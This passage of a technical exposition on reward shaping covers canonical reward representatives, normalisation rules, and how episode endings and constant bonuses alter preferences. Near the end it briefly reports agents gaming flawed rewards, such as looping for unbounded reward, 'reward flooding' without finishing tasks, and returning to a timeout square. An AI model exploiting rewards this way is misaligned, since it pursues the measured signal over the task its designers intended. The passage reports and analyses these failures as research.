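Because the two parts are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem applies to them. Any reward in the class of R has the form C(R) + grad Φ, and

‖C(R) + grad Φ‖² = ‖C(R)‖² + ‖grad Φ‖².

The representative is therefore the only member of its class with the smallest norm. In the example, its squared norm is 0.3, so the squared norm of the original reward splits as 1 = 0.3 + 0.7, and that of the shaped reward (−1, −1, 1, 0) splits as 3 = 0.3 + 2.7. *STARC* (2023) similarly proves that each of the larger classes that also allow next-state redistribution has exactly one smallest member, whatever the weights.

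A reward with a small norm can still be hard to read. The original reward has one nonzero entry and plainly means "go from A to B", whereas all four entries of its representative are nonzero.

The map from rewards to representatives is linear, so C(R) − C(Q) = C(R − Q). Since a representative is never longer than the reward it comes from,

‖C(R) − C(Q)‖ ≤ ‖R − Q‖.

Replacing two rewards by their representatives never moves them further apart. For example, the original reward and the penalised reward (0, 1, 0, −2) are a distance of 2 apart. The penalised reward has the representative (0, 0.5, 1, −1.5), and the distance between the representatives is about 1.67. This is the shortest distance between any member of one class and any member of the other, which makes representatives useful for comparing rewards. The replacement also doesn't increase the error in a learned reward. If a learned reward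 is within 0.1 of the true one, their representatives are also within 0.1 of each other, provided the norm uses the same weights throughout.

Linearity also means that doubling a reward doubles its representative. The construction removes shaping and leaves the scale alone.

### What the choice depends on

The canonical representative depends on the weights. If the transition from A to B gets weight 3 and the others keep weight 1, the divergence of the original reward becomes (3, −1.5), the solution is Φ = (−1, −0.25), and the representative is (−0.5, 0.125, 0.25, −0.125). Reward on the heavier transition counts more toward the total size, so the smallest member puts less there and more elsewhere.

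Each representative has the smallest norm under its own weights. With unit weights, the squared norm is 0.3 for the old representative and about 0.34 for the new one. With weight 3 on A to B, the squared norms are 0.48 and 0.375. Both representatives express the same preferences, though their numbers differ. Comparing two rewards by their representatives therefore requires the same weights for both, or identical rewards may appear different.

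The state weights make no difference on a finite graph. They only divide the divergence at each state by a positive number, which doesn't change whether it is zero. Multiplying all the transition weights by the same factor has no effect either.

The discount does matter, because it determines which terms count as shaping in the first place.

| Discount | Weight on A to B | Potential | Representative |
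|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | (−0.8, −0.2) | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) |
| 0.5 | 3 | (−1, −0.25) | (−0.5, 0.125, 0.25, −0.125) |
| 0.9 | 1 | (−2.76, −2.24) | (−0.28, 0.25, 0.25, −0.22) |
| 1 | 1 | Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |

As the discount approaches 1, the representative approaches (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), which differs from the representative at exactly 1. The construction removes constant rewards at every discount below 1 but keeps them at 1, because they are no longer shaping terms there.

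### Computing it by least squares

Finding the smallest member of a class is a weighted least-squares problem, the kind statisticians solve to fit a line to data. The potential should make

Σ w(t) [R(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)]²

as small as possible, and what is left inside the brackets is the representative. Setting the derivative with respect to each Φ(s) to zero gives back the equations ΔΦ = div R.

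Each bracket involves at most two values of Φ, so most coefficients in the equations are zero when there are many states and few transitions from each. Standard software can take advantage of this. *Decomposing force fields as flows on graphs reconstructed from stochastic trajectories* (2024) splits flows on graphs similarly, by solving a sparse least-squares problem for the gradient part and taking the remainder as the other part.

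Writing out the full projection as a matrix scales much worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives such a matrix for rewards that depend on states and actions, with known transition probabilities, but describes it as requiring too much computation when there are many states. The paper also outlines a way to learn the potential step by step, but does not implement it. Another option is to represent the potential with a neural network and train it to make the remaining reward as small as possible. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses such networks to search a class of equivalent rewards for the one that minimises a chosen differentiable objective. The reward itself does not have to be differentiable.

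Subtracting the gradient of any bounded potential leaves a reward in its original equivalence class, so a poorly fitted potential does not change the preferences. However, a poor fit can give two equivalent rewards different representatives, because their fitting errors may differ.

### What sampled transitions do to the answer

In a large environment nobody can list all the transitions, so programs fit the potential to a sample. Averaging the squared brackets over a sample weights each transition by how often it occurs. If half of the sampled transitions go from A to B and a sixth are of each other kind, the fit converges on (−0.5, 0.125, 0.25, −0.125), the representative for weight 3.

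Transitions missing from the sample cause a more serious problem. Suppose all the data come from an agent that alternates between A and B. Only two transitions then have any weight, so the two values of Φ can fit them exactly. The fit is Φ = (−4/3, −2/3), which leaves a reward of zero on both transitions. Any other reward, including the original with its sign reversed, is also reduced to zero on these transitions, so representatives restricted to these data cannot be used to distinguish any two rewards. Applying the fitted potential to the two unseen transitions as well gives (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3). This is the same reward that came from shaping with the best expected returns. It is in the right class, but it is not the smallest member when all four transitions have weight.

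Jenner and colleagues' paper is theoretical, with no experiments. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) tests the removal of shaping in practice. Robust training looks for a policy that does well under the worst reward in a set of plausible ones. An adversary changes the reward to lower the agent's return, and the agent adapts. The set usually contains many equivalent rewards, so the adversary can waste updates moving between them. In a small grid world, Liu and colleagues measured how much of each adversary update was pure shaping. The share stayed substantial with ordinary rewards and was close to zero with projected ones. The agent trained on projected rewards also reached a higher worst-case return.

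The researchers compared several ways of choosing the potential on five simulated robot tasks, each with two kinds of robust training. One was a least-squares fit to transitions from the current policy, with later steps discounted. The weights in this fit, and therefore its target, change as the policy learns. When the researchers perturbed the rewards or moved the goal, agents trained with the least-squares fit had a higher average return than the unprojected baseline in all ten comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals, from five training runs each, were clearly separate in five of the ten. A random, untrained potential beat the baseline in only three, which suggests that the gain came from removing shaping rather than adding it. A projection that minimised a different measure of size, matched to the type of robust training, did better than least squares in nine of the ten.

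One detail of their grid-world method conflicts with the theorem. To make the potential unique, they require it to be zero at the starting state, which also leaves returns from there unchanged. They treat this as a harmless convention that still gives the full projection. That would be true on a connected graph without discounting, where adding a constant to the potential doesn't change the shaping term. With a discount below 1, the potential in their grid world is already unique, and the requirement changes the answer. In the two-state world, requiring Φ(A) = 0 turns the original reward into (0, 5/6, 1/3, 1/6) and the equivalent reward (−1, −1, 1, 0) into (−1, −1/2, 0, −1/2), so two rewards in the same class get different representatives.

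Liu and colleagues also bound the error from fitting to a finite sample. Apart from logarithmic terms, their bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of sampled trajectories, so halving it takes about sixteen times as much data. The proof assumes that the fitting problem is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. This can be true when the potentials are stored in a table, but may not be when they are represented by a neural network.

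### Infinite state spaces

With infinitely many states, integrals replace the sums, and the weights become measures, which assign a weight to each set of states or transitions. Rewards and potentials must be square-integrable, so that their norms are finite. The construction needs two further conditions.

If the gradient could turn small potentials into arbitrarily large rewards, the divergence might not exist for every reward. Jenner and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, for any set of states, the total weight of the transitions out of the set and the total weight of those into it are each at most a fixed multiple of the set's weight. If the total weight of all transitions is also finite, there is again an explicit formula for the divergence. At a state s, it is the net outflow from a very small region around s, divided by the region's weight.

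Even then, a class may have no smallest member. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has a single transition, back to itself. Every state has weight 1, the transition at state n has weight 1/n², and γ is 1/2. A reward of 1 everywhere has a finite norm. The potential that is −2 on the first N states and 0 on the rest cancels the reward on those N states, and the norm of what remains approaches zero as N grows. It never reaches zero, because that would require a potential of −2 on every state, which is not square-integrable when every state has weight 1. Here the state weights do matter, because they determine which potentials are available.

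To exclude such cases, Jenner and colleagues assume that γ is below 1 and that, for any set of states, the total weight of transitions that start and end inside the set is at least some fixed fraction of the set's weight. Roughly, every state needs a self-loop with non-negligible weight. In the example above, that fraction falls to zero as n grows.

They expect weaker conditions to be enough, and an important case supports them. Let the weight of a transition be the discounted frequency with which some policy makes it, and the weight of a state the discounted frequency with which the policy visits it. The transitions out of a set then weigh exactly as much as the set. The transitions into it weigh at most 1/γ times as much, because each arrival counts as a visit one step later. It follows that

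‖grad Φ‖ ≥ ‖Φ‖ − γ‖Φ‖/√γ = (1 − √γ)‖Φ‖.

A potential with a small gradient must itself be small, as the proof requires. Weights taken from a policy's own behaviour therefore guarantee that there is a smallest reward function among the equivalent ones, even without self-loops.

Square-integrable potentials can still be unbounded, and an unbounded potential can change which policy is best. An infinite state space therefore requires separate checks that a divergence-free representative exists and that it preserves preferences.

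### The older decomposition without discounting

Mathematicians have long used an undiscounted version of the theorem, the Hodge decomposition. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, explains it using only linear algebra. The decomposition applies to flows along the edges of a graph, where the flow from i to j is minus the flow from j to i. The gradient has no discount, and the divergence is again its negative adjoint. Lim also picks the representative of a class that is orthogonal to the redundant part, and compares this to choosing the shortest solution when a system of equations has many. He remarks that practitioners dislike equivalence classes, partly because they are awkward to program.

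The Hodge decomposition has three parts, while the decomposition in Jenner and colleagues' theorem has two. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) states the Hodge decomposition in a general form, and *Helmholtz-Hodge Decomposition on Graphs* (2024) derives a version with a different definition of curl. In Lim's version, one part is a gradient, another consists of circulations around triangles, and the third, the harmonic part, circulates around larger holes in the graph. When the flows represent people's preferences between pairs of items, the circulating parts represent cyclic preferences.

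Rewards do not fit this framework directly, because the reward for going from A to B need not be minus the reward for going back, and staying in place can also have a reward. A flow on two nodes joined by an edge is a single number and is always a gradient, whereas the two-state world has four independent rewards, and shaping accounts for only two of those four dimensions. Jenner and colleagues define curl on diamonds instead of triangles because of this asymmetry and because of discounting.

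Rewards can still be split into three parts. Lim's argument requires only that the curl of every gradient is zero, which is true of the discounted curl. The divergence-free part of a reward on a finite graph therefore splits into a part built from diamonds and a harmonic part with zero curl. On a diamond-complete graph, every reward with zero curl is a gradient, so the harmonic part is zero. The fork has no diamonds with two different paths, so its representative, with 0.25 on the left and −0.25 on the right, is entirely harmonic.

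### Splitting temporal-difference errors

Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, apply a similar decomposition to the errors that drive many learning algorithms. Such an algorithm keeps an estimate V(s) of the return from each state. After a transition it computes the temporal-difference error,

R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s),

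and adjusts V(s) accordingly. The formula is potential shaping with V as the potential. In Jenner and colleagues' decomposition, the divergence-free part of the error would thus be C(R) whatever the estimates were, and only the gradient part would change during learning.

Zhang and colleagues weight transitions by how often the policy makes them, with discounting, and also split the errors into two orthogonal parts. They put the discount in a different place, however. Their counterpart of the gradient is u(s′) − γu(s), where u is a function on states, and this is not potential shaping. It can be rewritten as

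γ[γu(s′) − u(s)] + (1 − γ²)u(s′).

The first term is shaping with the potential γu. The second rewards the agent for arriving in states where u is high, so subtracting the whole expression from a reward can change preferences. For the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) with unit weights, the best fit is u = (0.2, 0.8), which leaves (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2, −0.4). Under the original reward, an agent that starts in B gets a return of 0 whether it stays there or moves to A and stays. Under the remaining reward, it gets −0.8 for staying in B and 0.1 for moving to A and staying.

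Zhang and colleagues use the split to update their algorithm's estimates, not to choose among rewards. The algorithm, HodgeFlow Policy Search, updates with the gradient-like part of the error and discards the remainder, which is the part a representative reward would keep. They tested it on five control tasks in which a "hold" action repeated the last action other than "hold", which the agent could not observe. The algorithm had the highest final average return on three of the five. On a lunar-landing task, its final average return was 146, compared with 169 for a network with its own memory.

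They interpret the size of the remainder as a measure of how far the environment departs from the Markov property. Their theorem supports this for errors averaged over actions and next states, but they acknowledge that random transitions and imperfect estimates can add to the remainder for single transitions. A random policy alone can also add to it. In the two-state world, an agent that chooses between its two options by a fair coin flip has exact values V(A) = 0.75 and V(B) = 0.25, and its errors for AA, AB, BA and BB are (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125). Matching the errors for AA and BB requires u(A) = −0.75 and u(B) = −0.25, but the error for AB would then have to be 0.125 instead of 0.375. The remainder is therefore not zero, even though the world is Markov and deterministic and the values are exact.

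## Other rules for picking a representative

Potential shaping leaves one free number per state, so any rule that adds one independent equation per state picks a single member of each equivalence class. Zero divergence is one such rule. Others fix the reward of a particular action, an average reward or a value, and they differ in what a user has to know to solve for the potential. Below, adding grad Φ to the original reward gives the representative. (The previous section subtracted it, so here the divergence-free reward of the two-state example comes from Φ(A) = 0.8 and Φ(B) = 0.2.)

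### A known reward for one action

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice have the same problem when they infer people's payoffs from a series of choices. They usually pick one action, the anchor, and set its reward to zero in every state. The anchor is typically doing nothing or keeping the status quo. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) traces the rule to John Rust's 1987 model of how a manager decided when to replace bus engines.

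For the shaped reward of the anchor to be zero on average, the potential must satisfy

Φ(s) = E[R(s, anchor, s′) + γΦ(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation for a policy that always takes the anchor, so Φ(s) is the expected return from taking it in every state from s onward. Solving the equation requires knowing where the anchor leads from each state, but not where the other actions lead. If the anchor has several possible outcomes, only their average reward becomes zero.

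If staying put is the anchor in the two-state world, the original reward (0, 1, 0, 0) already gives zero for staying, so Φ is zero. Under the equivalent reward (−1, −1, 1, 0), always staying has return −2 from A and 0 from B, and shaping with these values leads back to (0, 1, 0, 0). If moving is the anchor, Φ is the return from alternating, 4/3 from A and 2/3 from B, and the representative is (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3). The representative anchored on staying looks like a bonus for going from A to B, and the one anchored on moving looks like a penalty for staying. We cannot tell from behaviour which description is right, so anyone who wants to read the numbers as real payoffs needs outside evidence that the anchor is worth nothing.

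### Zero mean and zero value are the same condition

When no single action is a natural reference, we can use a reference policy μ instead. We can then require either that the average reward under μ is zero in every state or that the expected return of μ is zero from every state. Both rules give the same reward.

To see this, let m(s) be the average reward in state s when μ chooses the action, and V(s) the expected return of μ from s. Then

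V(s) = m(s) + γE[V(s′)],

where the average is over the next states that μ leads to. If V is zero in every state, the equation reduces to m(s) = 0. Conversely, if m is zero in every state, μ earns nothing on average at any step, wherever it goes, so V is zero.

Shaping lowers every policy's value at each state s by Φ(s), so the value of μ becomes zero exactly when Φ is the value of μ under the original reward. This potential is unique when γ is below 1. In the two-state world, if μ picks each action with probability 1/2, its values are 0.75 and 0.25, and the representative is (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125). These are also the policy's temporal-difference errors from the previous section, because with exact values the error equals the shaped reward.

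*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* treats all these rules as cases of one equation. With r(s, a) for the average reward of action a in state s, a statewise affine constraint has the form

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), summed over actions,

where the user chooses μ and g. If μ always takes the anchor and g is zero, this is Rust's rule. The anchor may also differ from state to state. Requiring μ to have some value h(s) other than zero amounts to setting g(s) = h(s) − γE[h(s′)]. The potential is now the value of μ under the reward R − g, so each constraint again selects exactly one reward. A medical researcher could take μ to be standard care and estimate g from past patients' outcomes.

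### What the constraint buys in estimation

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the same constraints. Both papers assume a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational agent. At each step every action carries an extra random payoff, which the agent sees and the researcher does not, and the agent takes the action with the best total. If the extra payoffs follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q also counts the benefit of seeing future extra payoffs before choosing. Shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state equally and so leaves these probabilities alone.

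The logarithm of the choice probabilities is a member of the equivalence class that can be read directly from behaviour. Under the original reward, an agent of this kind in the two-state world moves about 67% of the time in A and 57% of the time in B. The logarithms are (−1.12, −0.40, −0.56, −0.84), which is the original reward shaped with the agent's own values, about 2.24 and 1.68. (Direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots, relies on a similar representative.) This reward is enough to compare policies while the dynamics and discount stay the same, because every member of the class then gives the same difference in expected return between two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues use it to construct confidence intervals for policy values without assuming a simple formula for the reward. A normalisation is needed to interpret individual rewards or predict behaviour under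 new dynamics.

The 2025 paper's algorithm, GenPQR, gets from the logarithms to a normalised reward in three steps:

1. Fit a classifier that predicts the agent's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Treat the result, minus g, as a reward and estimate the Q-values of the reference policy μ.
3. From each Q-value, subtract the average Q-value under μ in that state, then add g.

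With staying as the anchor and g = 0, always staying has return −2.24 from A and −1.68 from B under the logarithmic reward. Moving from A once and then staying has return −0.40 − 0.84 = −1.24, which is 1 more than staying in A. Moving from B once and then staying has return −0.56 − 1.12 = −1.68, the same as staying in B. The resulting reward is (0, 1, 0, 0), recovered from choice probabilities alone. It is in the units of the random payoffs, so if their spread is unknown, choices determine the reward only up to a positive factor.

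The choice of constraint affects the estimate's accuracy. The paper's error bound contains the square root of the largest ratio between μ(a | s) and the agent's probability of taking that action. In the example, this factor is about 1.75 for the anchor rule and 1.24 for the uniform policy. It is 1 if μ is the agent's own policy, but the researcher then needs another source for g.

An earlier method, DeepPQR, requires a fixed anchor action and learns one of its main quantities only from transitions where the agent took that action. The paper compared the two methods on simulated data with the same estimated policy. With 200 trajectories and a rarely chosen anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were close, at 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions rose to 40, anchor transitions became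 scarce and DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. Both methods used the anchor rule in these comparisons, so GenPQR's gains came from its estimation method.

A further experiment tested a different constraint by adding a second data set that recorded states and outcomes but no actions. This made it possible to estimate g for the agent's own policy. With 5,000 extra trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor. With only 100, there was no clear difference. In these simulations, choices followed the assumed model. If real people choose differently, the procedure still returns a unique reward, but that reward may differ from their actual one.

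### The optimal advantage

The optimal advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the best expected return from the state. It is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. Shaping with the best expected returns, Φ = V*, produces a reward whose average for each action is that action's optimal advantage. This rule is equivalent to requiring a zero mean under an optimal policy, and in the two-state world it is the same as making "move" the anchor.

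Unlike the rules with a fixed reference policy, this one is not linear. Reversing the sign of the original reward gives (0, −1, 0, 0), under which the best return from either state is 0. The optimal advantage therefore equals the reversed reward, (0, −1, 0, 0), whereas a linear rule would give (2/3, 0, 0, 1/3). Applying the rule also requires solving the whole decision problem first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that developers may nevertheless be using this representative without knowing it. If people compare two short clips of behaviour by how far each falls short of optimal decisions, rather than by how much reward it collects, a reward model trained in the usual way learns an approximation to the optimal advantage. Using it as a reward would do no harm if the approximation were exact. Always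 taking the action with the highest immediate reward would be optimal, and the discount used in training would not matter, because the best return from every state would be zero under any discount.

Approximation errors can harm performance in tasks that end. If the learned values around some loop add up to +0.01 instead of zero or less, an agent without discounting can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always try to finish, even when it should not. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials in small gridworlds, comparing an agent trained on the learned function with one that took the action with the highest value under that function. Performance differed in 75 trials, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of them. Adding comparisons that included steps after the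 end of the task, where the reward is zero, moved the highest value in each state closer to zero but did not remove the error.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it requires | Φ(A), Φ(B) | Reward (AA, AB, BA, BB) | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for staying | An anchor action and where it leads | 0, 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Zero mean (or zero value) under the uniform policy | A reference policy and where its actions lead | 0.75, 0.25 | (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125) | 0.31 |
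| Optimal advantage | The best expected return from each state | 4/3, 2/3 | (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3) | 0.56 |
| Zero divergence | A weight for each transition | 0.8, 0.2 | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) | 0.30 |

The second and fourth rewards are close because, with equal weights, both rules fix the sum of the rewards leaving each state. The zero-mean rule sets this sum to zero, while the zero-divergence rule sets it to γ times the sum of the rewards entering that state. The two rules would coincide if the discount γ were zero. When outcomes are random, the first three rules need transition probabilities, whereas the zero-divergence rule needs only the possible transitions and their weights.

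### Rewards for people to read

Unlike these rules, the method in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, by Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave, is designed to find a reward that a person can easily understand. It searches the class for the reward with the lowest cost, where the cost stands for difficulty of reading. One kind of cost, the average of either |r| or log(1 + |r|) over transitions, favours sparse rewards, in which most entries are near zero. The other kind favours smooth rewards by applying the same two functions to the difference between consecutive rewards. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing users the rewards found with several costs, since a reward can be easy to read for more than one reason.

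In the example, the choice of cost determines which reward is selected. The absolute values in each of the table's four rewards add up to 1, the lowest total in the class, so all four tie on the average of |r|. The logarithmic version has a single minimum, the original reward (0, 1, 0, 0). The smoothness cost based on absolute differences, with every pair of consecutive transitions counted equally, favours the optimal advantage, but it is unchanged if a constant is added to that reward, because the constant cancels in every difference. These searches need transitions on which to evaluate the cost, but not transition probabilities.

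Jenner and Gleave added shaping to simple rewards in 10 by 10 gridworlds, in one case using random potentials. Minimising either kind of cost function recovered something close to the simple reward. Reward models learned from simulated comparisons or demonstrations were harder to simplify. In the gridworlds they still looked noisy after the search, and in a task where a car has to climb a hill, the search made them much simpler but left some noise. Since the search could remove shaping from the true reward, the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned models. Exposing such error is useful to someone checking a reward model before use.

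Jenner and Gleave also warn that the displayed reward may be easier or harder to train on than the original. An algorithm that stops early could therefore learn different behaviour from each one.

### Why the choice affects learning speed

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values, mentioned earlier, makes this effect precise for learners that keep a table of Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), first published in 2003, proves it by induction. Suppose that at some point the unshaped learner's table still exceeds the shaped learner's by exactly Φ(s). After the same transition, the shaped learner corrects its entry in proportion to

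R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and the unshaped learner in proportion to

R + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The two expressions are equal, so both entries change by the same amount and the gap between them stays Φ(s) throughout learning. The result holds for greedy action selection, greedy selection with occasional random actions, and the Boltzmann rule.

Picking a representative and starting all estimates at zero is therefore the same as picking a starting guess. One example is a learner in the two-state world that always takes the action with the higher estimate and stays put if there is a tie. With the original reward and estimates starting at zero, it stays in A forever, because each stay earns 0 and leaves the estimate at 0. The other three rewards in the table penalise staying in either state. With any of them, the learner stays once in each state, which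 pushes its estimate for staying there below zero, and then alternates between A and B forever.

Wiewiora notes that such effects can be very large in tasks with a distant goal. If the initial values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially.

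The benefit of a representative also depends on the learner's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learner on a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal advantage as its reward. It quickly learned good behaviour when all estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or all at −1. If the estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the learner has to keep trying them all. If they start at −1, the first action it tries looks good even when it is a mistake.

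Even shifting the shaped rewards by a constant can affect learning. Müller and Kudenko tested various shifts when training neural networks on the hill-climbing car task, where each step gives a reward of −1. They kept the potential at zero in final states, so the shifts did not change the task. Only shifts of 0 and 1 led to reliable solutions, and 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked best. On a grid with the same penalty, the shift that their formula recommended was less reliable. It created a large bonus for ending an episode, including when time ran out, and some runs learned to return to the square where an earlier attempt had been cut off.

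*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict and cites work proving that some forms of shaping help learners that build a model of their environment.

### Potentials that follow the learner

A learner doesn't have V* at the start, but it has an estimate that improves. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use a constant η times the current estimate as the potential. They prove that no fixed potential gives the same updates, so this method is not equivalent to choosing different initial values. If learning converges, the potential settles at η/(1 + η) times V*. In the two-state world with η = 1/4, the reward ends up at (−2/15, 4/5, 0, −1/15), one fifth of the way from (0, 1, 0, 0) to the optimal advantage.

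On 40 Atari games, the method improved a standard learner's score by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubled it in 5, and lowered it in 6. These counts overstate the method's benefit, because for each game the researchers reported the best of six values of η, with five runs each. In a small gridworld, where they solved for the values directly, the best setting needed about 20% fewer rounds of updates.

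The theory does not cover the settings that worked best. The convergence proof requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at the discount of 0.99 used for Atari, but the best overall value was about 2. Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that values larger than they can justify seem to work.

In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) try to avoid one part of the gauge freedom, the constant that can be added to every value, by training a network to learn only the difference in value between two states. They used this network in PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy based on estimates of how much better each action was than expected.

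The constant matters again when the algorithm computes those estimates, because they depend on γV(s′) − V(s), which changes by (γ − 1)c when c is added to both values. The researchers first set the value at the start of each trajectory to zero. This leaves the policy update correct on average but can make it noisier, because the missing constant differs between trajectories. They then used the learned differences to place the starting states of a batch on a common scale, and this second rule was needed for good results in most of the games they tested. With it, the method scored higher than ordinary PPO on 30 of 49 Atari games, with ten runs per game. Its average score was about 139,000 on Video Pinball, compared with about 37,000 for PPO, and about 1,200 on Centipede, compared with about 4,400 for PPO.

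## Normalisations that change preferences

The rules in the previous section are safe because each adds a complete shaping term, with the right discount, to trajectories that never end. Training often departs from these conditions. Engineers stop episodes, subtract averages, clip large rewards and add exploration bonuses, and any of these steps can make a worse policy look better. A small correction usually restores the original preferences.

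### Episodes that end

Suppose an agent can leave a building through one of two exits, with no discounting. The first exit gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. A designer assigns a potential of 2 to the second exit and 0 to every other state. Shaping raises the second exit's reward from 0 to 2, so an optimal agent now takes it instead of the first exit, which still gives 1.

The cause is the last term of the telescoping sum, γ^N Φ(s_N) for an episode of N steps, which the agent can influence by choosing where to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one exit has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the agent prefers the exit with reward 0 at any discount factor above 10/99. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving the shaping reward out of the final transition, but this does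 not work because the sum then ends with the potential of the state just before the exit, which can cause the same problem.

He solves this by treating the potential as zero at the state where a trajectory stops. The shaping terms then add up to −Φ(s₀) again, whichever exit the agent takes. If another trajectory passes through the same state without stopping, the state can keep its usual potential in that trajectory.

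The original guarantee fails here because the software leaves out part of the shaped reward. With a discount of 1/2, a potential of 4 at the second exit causes the same reversal, since the shaping term for entering it is 4/2 = 2. In the standard model, a finished task is a state that loops back to itself for ever with reward 0. Shaping changes the reward on that loop to 4/2 − 4 = −2 per step. Discounted back to the start, these rewards add up to

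−2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = −2,

which cancels the 2 exactly. Software that ends the episode on arrival never charges the agent for the loop. If the exit has potential zero, the loop's shaping reward is zero too, and stopping early leaves nothing out.

Without discounting, the loop's shaping reward is Φ − Φ = 0, so it doesn't cancel the bonus for entering. Grześ proves that in this case the potentials of the terminal states are harmless only if they are all equal. With discounting, even equal potentials matter, because a common value C adds γ^N C to the return, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to finish. He also shows that a terminal potential can disrupt games with several agents. In a game with final rewards of 10, 9 and −10, a large enough potential on the worst outcome makes it a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

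Grześ also sets the last state's potential to zero when a time limit cuts off the trajectory. This is right if the limit is part of the task. But often the limit is only there to make data collection easier, and the algorithm adds an estimate of the value the agent would have collected had it continued. In that case, the last state should keep its ordinary potential, which cancels the −Φ in the estimated value.

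A potential learned by a neural network will not be zero in terminal states unless the designer sets it to zero there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) trains a potential on a vision-language model's judgements of which of two images is closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero in terminal states and keep it between 0 and 0.9 elsewhere. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the step that reaches it still gives at least 0.1 after shaping.

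The zero rule, which gives every terminal state a potential of 0, preserves preferences but can mislead an agent early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* studies a grid world with lava, where the potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Falling into lava ends the episode, so lava also has potential 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. The shaping total over a whole episode is the same whether it ends in lava or at the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But early in training, a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in lava.

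### A constant for every step

When episodes vary in length, adding a positive constant to every reward favours longer episodes. Suppose one route takes one step and has a total reward of 1, while another takes three steps and has a total reward of 0. Without discounting, adding 1 per step changes the totals to 2 and 3, so the agent would prefer the second route, which was originally worse. A negative constant favours shorter episodes and can make the agent choose a quick, poor ending over a slower, better one.

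With a discount below 1, the zero rule for terminal states repairs this as well. A constant c is shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1). If that potential drops to zero at the end, the bonus on the last step becomes c/(1 − γ) instead of c, which is the value of receiving c for ever. Take the two routes with a discount of 0.9 and c = 1, and let every reward on the longer route be zero. Without the correction their returns are 2 and 2.71. With a bonus of 10 on the last step they are

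1 + 10 = 11 and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10,

so the original difference of 1 is back. Without discounting, this bonus would be infinite. The designer can instead fix a maximum length and, when an episode ends early, pay the constant for all the unused steps at once.

The same problem affects any normalisation that shifts the zero point, such as subtracting the mean reward or mapping the smallest reward to 0 and the largest to 1. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a policy update for learning from stored data. The update stays the same when every reward is multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, but they guarantee this only for continuing tasks.

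Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly also favour long episodes. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked a language model to write shaping rewards for small grid worlds. The two most common faults were "reward flooding", in which the agent builds up shaping reward without finishing the task, and misunderstanding the task or its programming interface. In one world with lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% with the model's first attempt, although results varied widely between runs.

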